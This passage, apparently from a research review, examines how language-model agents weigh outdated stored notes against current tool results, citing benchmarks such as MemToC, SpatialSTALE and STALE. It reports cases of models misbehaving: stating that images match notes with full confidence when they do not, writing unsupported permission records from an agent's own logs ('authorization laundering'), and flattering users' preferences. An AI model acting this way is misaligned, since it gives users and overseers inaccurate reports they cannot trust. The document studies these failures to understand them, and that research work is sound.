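Varlamov and colleagues tested three added instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a warning that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of correct answers the model kept by 13 percentage points, and an instruction to assess which source was more likely to be right raised it by 32. But the model followed correct tools less often, by 7 and 9 points, and declined to answer after a tool error less often, by 61 and 54 points. The third instruction, which let the model withhold its answer and flag the disagreement,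 largely preserved its behavior after errors but cut how often it followed a correct tool from 88% to 24%. Across the four models, the instructions increased the share of correct answers kept in 11 of 12 model-instruction pairs, but only three of those gains held under all three wordings of the task.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) also had mixed results. Afterward, Gemma 2 9B kept more of its correct answers and followed correct tools more often. Mistral 7B kept 41.8 points more of its correct answers but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often, so it had mainly learned to disregard tools.

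For some models, the result also depended on how the text was presented. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated wrong values 35 percentage points less often and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often. The other three models showed no significant change. A finding about notes returned to the prompt in one form may therefore not hold for notes returned in another.

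MemToC includes no commercial models, and most of its models are small by current standards. Its one larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, kept 21% of its correct answers when a tool gave a wrong one and followed correct tools 96% of the time. It was also the worst at declining to answer when the tool failed. Because this model is from a newer generation and ran with compressed weights, its results are weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

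Models don't always accept a tool's result, however. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove an expected part of an object, as one might remove an aircraft's engines, and asked ten models whether the part was visible. On the original photographs, the models correctly reported the part as present at least 93% of the time. On the edited ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the part was missing 44.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 57.6%. Adding the result of a simulated detector that correctly did not detect the part raised these rates only to 57.6% and 64.4%, respectively.

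The tool result may have had so little effect for two reasons. The models also had the photograph, and if they misread it, the detector's result contradicted what they took to be direct evidence. It can also be reasonable to doubt a detector that finds nothing, because the real detectors that Guo and colleagues tested often missed parts that were present. Still, the experiment shows that even large commercial models can favor a strong expectation over an accurate current observation.

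### What these results predict about notes

If the shop agent never calls the inventory tool, "40 units in stock" is the only stock figure in its prompt. The results for a passage on its own predict that it will act on the note. They may understate the risk, because the models in these experiments could fall back on a learned answer, whereas the shop agent's weights hold no stock count. The earlier formula for false promises assumed that an agent always acts on its note when it doesn't call the tool. That looks reasonable, since the three commercial models among those Jeripity Venkata tested followed a lone sentence 97–99% of the time, though accepting an order might have consequences that following a sentence about a film director does not.

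Notes could be harder to correct when they match what the model learned in training. Suppose the agent's notes and its weights both give the mug's old capacity, 300 millilitres, but the current catalogue gives 350. In a similar arrangement, GPT-4 followed its own background text about two times in three. An agent might be in this position when it has noted a software command that was common in its training data but has since changed. None of these experiments tested that case with an agent's notes.

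They also don't show which number the agent will use once it has called the tool, because 40 and 0 are then both text in the prompt. In MemToC, models favored the tool's answer over one that came from their weights and didn't appear in the prompt. A note does appear in the prompt, so that result isn't evidence that the agent will use the tool's 0. And if the agent reads its notes with the memory tool, both numbers are tool results, so a habit of deferring to tools would favor neither.

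Jeripity Venkata's test with an earlier answer comes somewhat closer, since the model's own words were in the conversation when the new source arrived. Four of the five models switched noticeably less often. But those words repeated what the model had learned, so the test can't separate their effect from that of the weights. Testing which of two passages a model follows requires putting both in the prompt and making sure its learned knowledge supports neither.

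The experiments also don't test whether an agent would look for new information itself, because the researchers supplied the conflicting text in the main tests. MemToC's standard prompt stated that the model couldn't call the tool again.

Most of these tests also end after one answer. But an agent that accepts the order might write "25 blue mugs promised, 15 left" in its notes, and the next session would start with a second false number derived from the first.

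## Whether a model favours text it wrote itself

When the shop agent reads "40 units in stock" on Thursday, it is usually reading its own words, and it might trust them more than the same sentence from someone else. Testing this requires separating the effect of authorship from the effect of having the sentence in the prompt, which is large by itself. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o mini read a wrong draft answer to each of 64 questions that it could answer correctly alone. It got 26.6% of them wrong when the prompt credited the draft to a teammate, 25.0% when it credited an unverified tool, 28.1% when it named no source, and 1.6% when there was no draft. No version of the prompt credited the draft to GPT-4o mini itself, so the test doesn't measure whether the model favours its own text.

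A model might defer to its own note because the wording is familiar, because it tries to stay consistent with what it said before, or because it copies whatever is in the prompt, whoever wrote it. These explanations predict different results if a researcher changes the note but not the tool's output.

| Explanation | Same note, now credited to another agent | Another model rewords the note, still credited to the agent |
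|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Same deference | Less deference |
| Consistency | Less deference | Same deference |
| Copying | Same deference | Same deference |

### Familiar wording

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models a question and two passages, one written by a model and one retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages led to different answers, only one of them correct. They kept the passages about the same length and randomized their order. They included only questions for which the model, when shown each passage alone, took its answer from that passage.

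When only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-4 answered 17.7% of the items from Natural Questions correctly. When only its own passage was right, it answered 91.3% correctly. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also did far worse when the retrieved passage was the correct one. To compare preferences, Tan and colleagues used the measure

D = (g − r) / (g + r),

where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. D is 1 if the model always follows the generated text and −1 if it always follows the retrieved text. On questions where the retrieved passage was right, D should be −1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 with passages it had written and 0.63 with passages from Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 13B scored 0.58 with its own and 0.40 with GPT-3.5's. So most of the preference was for model-written text in general, with a smaller extra preference for the model's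 own. Even that extra part is uncertain, because each pairing of models had its own set of questions.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether the models were favoring passages that agreed with their learned knowledge, the confirmation bias Xie and colleagues described. The preference remained on questions where the learned answer differed from both passages. It was better explained by two features of the text. Generated passages resembled the question more closely than retrieved ones did, and the preference grew as that gap widened. Generated passages were also complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of fixed length. When Tan and colleagues cut longer generated passages in the same way, D fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions.

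These models are old, but both features could matter for notes. A note that says "40 units in stock" closely resembles a customer's question about stock, while the inventory tool might return only a 0 in a field with a cryptic name. The agent could then prefer the note because of its form, regardless of who wrote it.

Models also tend to rate their own writing highly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traces this to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model, and models give such text higher scores.

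Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference while keeping the models' own wording out of the comparison. Each of ten models repeatedly picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, and then all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. The models' tastes were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified the selector half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the models did not favour their own selections once Chae and colleagues accounted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This fits the view that wording or real quality, rather than recognition of one's own choices, drives much of the self-preference in earlier studies.

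### Consistency with an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model sticks to an answer because the answer is its own.

1. The model chose between two latitudes for a city.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's answer or replaced it with "xx".
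3. The same prompt described advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.
4. The model gave a final answer.

Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Under contrary advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Part of the overall gap has little to do with resistance to evidence, because a model that cannot see its first answer sometimes gives a different one by chance, as GPT-4o did in 35.2% of cases with blank advice. The gap under contrary advice is more relevant to cases where a tool contradicts an agent's note. That gap was also large for o1-preview, which switched 36.2% of the time when it saw its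 answer and 81.8% when it did not, but small for GPT-4o, at 83.8% and 87.9%.

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it could not, which was no longer a significant difference. They conclude that seeing an answer makes the model more likely to keep it only if the answer is its own.

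Kumaran and colleagues also found a bias in the other direction, with models giving contrary advice far more weight than its stated accuracy justified. By Bayes' rule, a model that is 75% sure of its answer should still be 56% sure after an adviser with 70% accuracy contradicts it. When its answer was hidden, Gemma shifted on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which would leave it only 27% sure in this example. Supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to others' views.

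The two biases partly cancel, and the net effect differs between models. When the models could see their own answer and received contrary advice, Gemma ended up slightly overconfident in its answer, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o ended up underconfident by 0.25. If notes work the same way, one model might rely on "40 units in stock" for too long, and another might discard a correct note because of a single faulty reading.

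Where the text appears in the conversation may matter more than what the prompt says about its author. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the correctness or risk of the same action, such as a code change, in the model's own earlier turn and in a user message in a fresh conversation. Models rated actions in their own turn more favorably, especially bad ones. On coding problems, the chance that a model rated a working change above a broken one fell from 0.99 to 0.92 when the change was in its previous turn. The effect was strongest when the model had written the code itself, and often disappeared when another model had. So the model may need to recognize the text as its own, and familiar wording and consistency may combine to produce the effect.

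Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly telling the model it had written the code had little effect, typically less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, though their effect, about 0.4 on a seven-point scale, isn't much larger. When they labeled a selection "your own selection" instead of crediting it to "another language model", the average rating rose from 4.50 to 4.92 for a judge's own selections and from 4.48 to 4.91 for selections by others. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. Judges may also be easier to sway on which story elements work well together than on whether code is secure.

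Jeripity Venkata's finding fits the idea that position matters. GPT-5.5 resisted a contrary sentence more when its first answer appeared in its own turn than when the user reported that answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also finds that models correct an error in text from an external source but miss the identical error in their own output. The paper proposes that this happens because their training contained few examples of writers stopping to correct themselves. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models correct it more often, so they could recognize the mistake.

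A consistent agent can also ignore its tools. In a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents committed to a reading of a medical image and then received a false claim that contradicted it. When the claim came from a tool, agents using the weakest of four model tiers gave in 83.3% of the time, and those using the strongest gave in 7.7% of the time. The strongest agents were right not to give in, but they don't seem to have assessed the tool's finding. The agent using Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the correct finding or the corrupted one.

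### Copying what the notes contain

Agents often store records of past runs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, one writing code to query health records, one planning short driving paths and one identifying network attacks. The closer a new task was to a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. For the health-records agent, they measured the resemblance with software that detects code plagiarism. The resemblance doesn't prove copying, though, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

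Stronger evidence comes from cases where the stored outputs were wrong. Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same examples but replaced its recorded paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, and the gap grew over time if it had been storing every run. In that case, the agent could imitate each flawed path when producing the next.

| How the agent stored its runs | Health records: correct | Driving: successful |
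|---|---|---|
| No new records, only correct starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Runs that passed an automatic check | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

The automatic check for the health-records agent used only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, but this kept out many bad records. For the driving agent, a language model judged the runs, and the results were worse than storing nothing new. Adding records therefore helps only if something other than the agent's own report filters out the errors, or if that report happens to be informative.

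None of this shows that agents follow records because they wrote them. When Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples, which came from a public dataset, its performance also dropped quickly. This suggests that the agent copied bad examples whoever had produced them.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary conversations. When a model rereads its earlier replies, their errors, invented facts and quirks of style carry over into new ones. Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of later replies unchanged. But the summaries are themselves notes, so an error that survived into one would presumably carry over too.

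Kumaran and colleagues tested copying directly by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even and then showing it the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it wasn't simply repeating what it saw. But the error in that test was visible from the number itself. Copying may be more common when the text offers no sign of an error, as when the shop agent reads 40 and can't tell that it is out of date.

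### Notes that return without an author

The strongest evidence that models stay consistent with what they wrote comes from text in the model's own turn, but stored notes usually return elsewhere in the prompt. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes how an agent's unchecked guess can return from storage looking like the result of a lookup. The model's bias toward its own text may be weaker outside its turn, but the agent also has less reason to doubt a note that no longer looks like a guess.

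A model may not be able to tell on its own whose memory it is reading. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) linked a model either to a partner's memory or to a copy of its own, stored as internal numerical states instead of text. A Qwen model reported an inserted memory in 96.1% of answers when the partner's was linked and 1.1% when nothing was, but its answers barely distinguished the partner's memory from a copy of its own. Text notes carry more clues to who wrote them, such as style, so this is only weak evidence about how models treat them.

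Models can also treat an agent's own statements as proof. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers added an agent's log lines about its actions to the history from which a model wrote the agent's memory. Over three rounds, the model created 171 records of permissions supported only by those lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. The researchers did not compare these results with the same lines from another author, so the experiment does not show that the model accepted the lines because the agent wrote them.

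No published experiment appears to have changed only the author's name on a note while keeping the note and the observation that contradicts it the same. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) varied other features of stored memories, including their source wording. Chae and colleagues changed only the label, but their judges had no contrary evidence to weigh. Kumaran and colleagues came closest, with the same answer under a different author's name and the same contrary advice. However, their prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to doubt an answer whoever wrote it. Their test also set a guess about a city's latitude against another model's opinion, whereas the shop agent has to weigh a recorded count against a fresh one.

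## Experiments that show the agent a stale note and the current fact together

Several research teams have put an outdated note and the current fact in the same prompt, so the agent has nothing to look up. These experiments measure the chance that the agent follows its note after seeing the contrary evidence, which is d in the earlier formula for false promises. The agents often follow the note, but the rate depends on the model and on how plainly the two texts disagree.

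### An old map of a frozen lake

The most controlled of these experiments is SpatialSTALE, a test that *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) introduced, based on the game FrozenLake. In FrozenLake, a player crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each cell is either ice or a hole, and stepping into a hole ends the game.

1. They generated an 8 by 8 grid with holes in about a quarter of the cells and at least one safe route.
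2. They stored one note for each of the 64 cells, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". Every note was true at this point.
3. They flipped some cells from ice to hole or from hole to ice, always leaving a route open. The notes stayed as they were.
4. At every step, they gave the model the full current grid, its position, the goal and the number of steps left. The model chose up, down, left or right, and had 50 steps to reach the goal.

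The prompt always included the complete, correct grid, so a note could only repeat or contradict it. Following a note over the grid is therefore always wrong in this game.

Sun and Zhang compared four ways of handling the notes. In the first, the model received no notes, and in the second, it received all 64. In the third, it compared all 64 with the current grid in one pass and kept only those it did not judge stale. In the fourth, which they call OMCD, it checked the notes in batches of ten. The table gives the share of runs in which the model died when the flips fell in clusters, which made about nine of the 64 notes stale. Each figure comes from 250 runs, five on each of 50 grids.

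| Model | No notes | All 64 notes | Notes checked in one pass | Notes checked in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 66.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 34.8% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died in 186 runs with the unchecked notes and 70 without any notes. GLM-5.1 died in 54 runs with the unchecked notes and 4 without. Qwen3.6 died in 30 runs with them and 20 without, a difference that could be chance. The GLM-5.1 results may be unreliable, because its success rates are identical to the third decimal under three of the four methods in every setting, which looks like a copying error in the paper.

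GPT-4o's gap was also largest in the clustered setting, at 46.4 percentage points. It was 17.6 points when the flips were scattered over the grid and 15.6 points when cells flipped during the walk. In that last setting, GLM-5.1 died slightly less often with unchecked notes than with no notes.

The batch check makes it unlikely that the 64 extra lines of text did harm just by distracting the model. The check removed mainly stale notes and left most of the notes in the prompt, yet GPT-4o's death rate fell almost to its level without notes. Sun and Zhang also used the known state of the grid to remove exactly the stale notes. In the two settings with the most changes, GPT-4o then reached the goal 18 to 24 points more often than with unchecked notes.

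The timing of the deaths supports the same conclusion. The shortest route to the goal takes 14 steps. With unchecked notes, GPT-4o's fatal runs lasted 8.5 steps on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's lasted 7.8, compared with 12.7 and 16.1 without notes. On one grid, GPT-4o walked directly to cell (5,4), which was marked safe in a note but shown as a hole on the current grid, and died on its ninth step. After the batch check removed that note, GPT-4o went around the hole and reached the goal at step 26. Without notes, it wandered until its 50 steps ran out, two moves from the goal.

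### Spotting a stale note and acting on it

Sun and Zhang also tested whether the models could identify stale notes when asked. Each model received the notes and the current grid and labeled each note valid or stale. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged notes that really are stale) and recall R (the share of stale notes that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When the changes were scattered, GPT-4o flagged 98.4% of the stale notes, and 85.6% of the notes it flagged were stale, for an F1 of 0.914. All four models in the table had an average F1 above 0.88, while two small open-weight models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, averaged about 0.22 and 0.31.

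GPT-4o identified nearly every stale note when asked, but it died in three out of four clustered runs with the same kind of notes and grid in its prompt. The navigation prompt didn't ask it to compare the notes with the grid, and it apparently didn't do so reliably on its own. An agent like this in the shop could answer that 40 and 0 disagree if asked, and still accept the order.

The number of notes the model checks at once also matters. A single pass over all 64 notes lowered GPT-4o's death rate only from 74.4% to 66.0%, while checking in batches of ten lowered it to 31.6%. GPT-4o's F1 on scattered changes fell from 0.941 when it judged one note at a time to 0.914 in batches of ten and 0.878 in batches of twenty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly as well with a single pass as with batches.

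Better labels would not have helped GPT-4o much further. When Sun and Zhang replaced its judgments with the true labels, its success rate changed by no more than two points, which they could not distinguish from chance. Even with the batch check, GPT-4o reached the goal in only 32.8% of the clustered runs. They conclude that it still has trouble choosing safe moves, since it sometimes stepped into a hole after the misleading note was gone. In an appendix, they attribute many of these failures to missed stale notes, but the result with true labels fits trouble choosing safe moves better.

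Checked notes weren't clearly better than no notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the goal in 53.6% of clustered runs without notes and 49.6% with the batch check. This is unsurprising because the game's grid shows everything in the notes. Deployed agents keep notes because some of the information in them is not on the screen, so the experiment measures the harm that notes can do but almost none of their benefit.

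A small artificial world makes cause and effect unusually clear because the researchers know the truth about every cell, can trace a death to a particular note, and can rerun the same grid without that note. The results are good evidence that stale notes can harm an agent even with the correction in full view. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because the rates depend on how many notes are stale, how many cells are deadly and how well the model navigates. GPT-4o reached the goal in only 28.8% of clustered runs without notes, although an ordinary search program would find a route every time. Sun and Zhang call their figures lower bounds, but rates in practice could also be lower, since comparing one stock count with one tool result is easier than comparing 64 coordinates with a grid.

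### When the current fact is a picture

In another version, Sun and Zhang drew the current grid as a color image with a coordinate label in each cell, and left the notes as text. Qwen3.6 spotted stale notes almost as well as before, with an average F1 of 0.887, so the images were legible. F1 fell by 0.134 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.598 for GPT-4o, and by 0.830 for GLM-5.1, which scored only 0.067.

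GLM-5.1 almost always agreed with the note. When a note called a cell safe, GLM-5.1 flagged the note as stale 5.0% of the time if the cell was safe and 4.5% of the time if it was a hole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 1.4% and 92.5% of such notes, respectively. GLM-5.1 also described the images as matching the notes. In one case it said a cell was light blue ice when the image showed a dark hole. It reported full confidence in all 6,400 of its judgments.

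Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the notes dominated what GLM-5.1 reported about the image. But they didn't test whether it could read the cells without notes in the prompt. A model that couldn't read them at all and approved nearly every note would produce the same figures. GLM-5.1 never reached the goal from images alone, which suggests that it could hardly read them.

Even a partly outdated map is useful to a model in that position. In a small trial with 30 runs per setting, GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 0% without notes to between 6.7% and 23.3% with unchecked ones, and GPT-4o's rose from 3–7% to 10–20%. Qwen3.6, which could read the images, gained nothing. This fits the Bayesian rule that an agent should believe whichever source is more likely to be right, since most of the notes were still true. GLM-5.1's stated confidence is worrying because it would not show a user that the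 agent was relying on its notes.

### Changes that nobody announces

In FrozenLake, the note and the grid contradict each other about the same cell. People often reveal a change less directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user doesn't bring up cycling the second time, but an assistant that remembers both remarks should no longer plan a bicycle commute.

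They wrote 400 scenarios of this kind with the help of language models, and people reviewed each one. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. A user lives in Seattle, for example, and later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change reaches the old fact through a different one, as the broken leg does. Chao and colleagues placed the two conversations among 48 unrelated ones, for a history of about 150,000 tokens, and asked three separate questions:

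- a direct one, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- one that assumes the old state, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- one that mentions neither state but depends on the new one, such as a request for this week's commute plan

Another model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and when it was wrong, it had mostly rejected answers that the humans accepted. The table shows accuracy for three of the models that received the full history. In each cell, the first figure is for scenarios about a single fact, and the second is for scenarios in which a fact changes because another fact did.

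| Model | Direct question | Question that assumes the old state | Question that depends on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the models tested. It usually recognized a change when asked directly, but it was less accurate when it had to use the change without being prompted to look for it. Similarly, GPT-4o was better at spotting stale notes than at avoiding holes.

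The questions that assume the old state are harder to interpret. Such a question comes after the remark about the broken leg, so it is the newest evidence, and a reader told that "the user rides a bike every day" could reasonably conclude that the leg had healed. Chao and colleagues chose dates on which the injury should still matter, but a model that accepts the question's assumption may be deferring to the person asking rather than to the old remark.

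The last kind of question avoids this problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed it in 29% to 45% of cases. But a wrong answer can still mean that the model overlooked one remark in 150,000 tokens or didn't draw the inference, and Chao and colleagues accept that their test can't separate these causes. Their figures are therefore a poor estimate of d, which assumes that the agent has seen the contradiction.

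The full-history test also doesn't strictly use stored notes, because the old remark is just an earlier message. Chao and colleagues came closer by testing LightMem, which extracts memories from conversations and retrieves some of them for each question. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, LightMem retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. For questions that assumed the old state, the error rate was 99.0%. Chao and colleagues conclude that retrieving the newer evidence doesn't ensure that the answer will be based on it.

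When new evidence came in, LightMem compared it with the three most similar stored entries. These included the outdated entry 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The model correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle, but it still supplied neighborhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. The old Seattle memory ranked first in the retrieved list, and the best Austin memory ranked tenth.

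Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a system that settles the conflict when a new remark arrives. A model marks the stored memories that no longer hold, and the system then answers only from the rest. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Like the batch check in FrozenLake, it spares the model from settling the conflict while doing something else. But the same team designed CUPMEM and the test, and CUPMEM uses a fixed list of the kinds of facts that can change. On the questions that depend on the new state, it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro with the whole history.

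### Plain updates and competing versions

Models do much better when the update is explicit. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested frontier models on generated histories with statements of the form "X is now Y", and the models answered every question about these updates correctly when the history was in the prompt. Patel suggests that they simply use the last mention. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on 78 questions from LongMemEval, a set of longer conversations with less tidy updates, when it received the two or so relevant sessions. It scored 35% and 9% on the direct questions in *STALE*, where the history was far longer and the change was only implied. An inventory tool that returns 0 for blue mugs is closer to Patel's explicit updates than to the implied changes in *STALE*.

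In Patel's main result, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 77% when it had to rewrite a 300-character set of notes after each session and answer from those alone. The model never saw the current fact again, so the drop doesn't show that it trusts stale notes over fresh observations. Most errors came from notes that had dropped the fact or kept the old value. For example, when asked where a person named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her.

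With a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68% to 28% as the history grew to about 48 sessions. It stayed at 28% when Patel allowed 24 times as much text in the notes.

Showing a model the old version of a fact alongside the new one can also lower its accuracy. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations in which a user changes a preference. Qwen3-8B, running with the memory system Mem0, was right 53.06% of the time when it received only the updated preference, but 26.38% when it received both versions. The two groups contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two memory policies that ranked the same statement first for each question, but one also kept all the older versions. When the statements had no dates, accuracy under that policy was 29.5 points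 lower for one model and 65.6 points lower for another. Models have little basis for choosing among undated versions, so guessing may explain much of the difference.

Conflicting memories can be worse than none. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the memory store held both the correct answers and the misconceptions, 53.0% of answers were false, compared with 23.0% without memory.

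Xiang and colleagues also tested cases where a user's remembered preference conflicts with evidence, such as when another laptop has better specifications than the user's favorite. With the full conversation in the prompt, Qwen3-8B followed the evidence in 0.67% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 59.67%. However, these memories are the user's own opinions, and models tend to agree with users, so the test partly measures flattery. That would be less of a factor with an agent's note about a stock count.

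An instruction to use memory only when appropriate improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on these conflicts by 31.6%, but it lowered scores by 13% to 21% on tasks where the model should have used the remembered preference. Asking "Are you sure?", which gave the model no new evidence, made results worse on average with every memory method. Xiang and colleagues argue that the question entrenches answers already shaped by memory. They didn't test this against the simpler explanation that a challenge makes the model abandon correct answers, as Kumaran and colleagues' results on criticism would suggest.

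### When the fresh observation is the wrong one

All these tests treat the newer information as correct, so an agent that always believed the latest text would score perfectly on most of them. In the shop, that agent would turn away a customer whenever the tool queried the wrong warehouse. To measure the mistake of trusting a wrong observation over a correct note, researchers have to falsify the observation.

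*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports an experiment of this kind on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They tested six kinds of replacement on three models, producing 3,175 altered runs. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they graded.

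In 54.8% of the graded runs, the agent got the answer right without acknowledging that the earlier output was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed false passages that read well. The choice of model mattered most, with GPT-4.1 recovering 94–98% of the time, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 71–78%.

These agents did far better than the models in Varlamov and colleagues' MemToC test, which mostly repeated a wrong tool result. But those models were mostly smaller and could not call the tool again, while these agents could gather further evidence. The agents had also answered every question correctly before the change, so they may have known some of the answers from training. Their high recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that they weighed the false output and rejected it.

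*ToolGate* (2026) gives a more direct count of how often a faulty tool leads an agent to abandon a correct answer, using agents that work with images. In 309 cases, an agent had the right answer before a tool call and the tool then returned something false. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). A model judged which outputs were false, so the count is approximate. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that the damage is greatest when the model's own answer already had more support than the tool's output could be expected to have. Under the Bayesian rule, the agent should keep its answer in those cases.

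An agent that recovers from a false tool output without mentioning the error also leaves that output in its history. If the harness later replaces the conversation with a summary, the false output could enter the notes as a finding, and the next session would have no record that another tool call had contradicted it.

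## How the labelling, date and source of a note change deference to it

The notes in SpatialSTALE, the frozen-lake test, all had the same form, so the test couldn't show which features of a note make a model follow it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) varied the heading that marks a note as a note, the note's date and source, and whether it came before or after the current fact in the prompt. They used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, in sizes of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They chose these sizes partly because of hardware limits, and all four models are far smaller than those that usually run agents.

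### Notes the agent needs and notes it could do without

The experiment has two suites of 150 scenarios each. In the Benefit suite, the agent can't do the task without the stored fact, such as when a user asks it to book "my usual airline". In the Safety suite, the prompt also contains the current value, so the agent could ignore its notes and still be right.

One Safety scenario concerns a meeting room. A calendar entry in the prompt always correctly gives Room B. The agent has either no note, a note that gives Room B, a stale note that gives Room A, or one note for each room. It picks one of three options. Hu and Ramachandran repeated each scenario with the options in every rotated order and averaged the results, so a tendency to pick the first option would not affect the score.

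They kept two measures apart:

stale-value reliance = share of trials in which the model picks the outdated value

Δ = accuracy with the note − accuracy without any note

A negative Δ means the note did more harm than good. In the Benefit suite, a model without the note can only guess and is right about a third of the time, so a stale note can't lower its accuracy by more than about 0.35. In the Safety suite, every model was right at least 98% of the time without a note, so almost every choice of the outdated value counts as net harm.

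In the Benefit suite, reliance on the stale note was 0.92 for the smallest model, 0.99 for the next smallest and 1.00 for the two largest. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the suite can't really show that, because nothing in the prompt contradicted the note, the model had no tool to call, and it had to name one of three options. By the Bayesian standard, it should have picked the note's value. The result does confirm that an agent acts on a note when it has no other evidence.

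The suite is more informative when the notes contain both the old and the current value. In those cases, the two smaller models picked the old value half the time, and the two larger ones picked it at most 1% of the time.

In the Safety suite, a plain stale note did little damage. The 0.6B model (B stands for billions of parameters) followed it instead of the calendar in 19% of cases, and the other three models almost never did.

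### Making the stale note look newer

Hu and Ramachandran then made the stale note more plausible in three steps, for example by making it look more recent. They don't define what each step adds. The table shows how much the agents relied on the stale value at each level.

| Model | Plain stale note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
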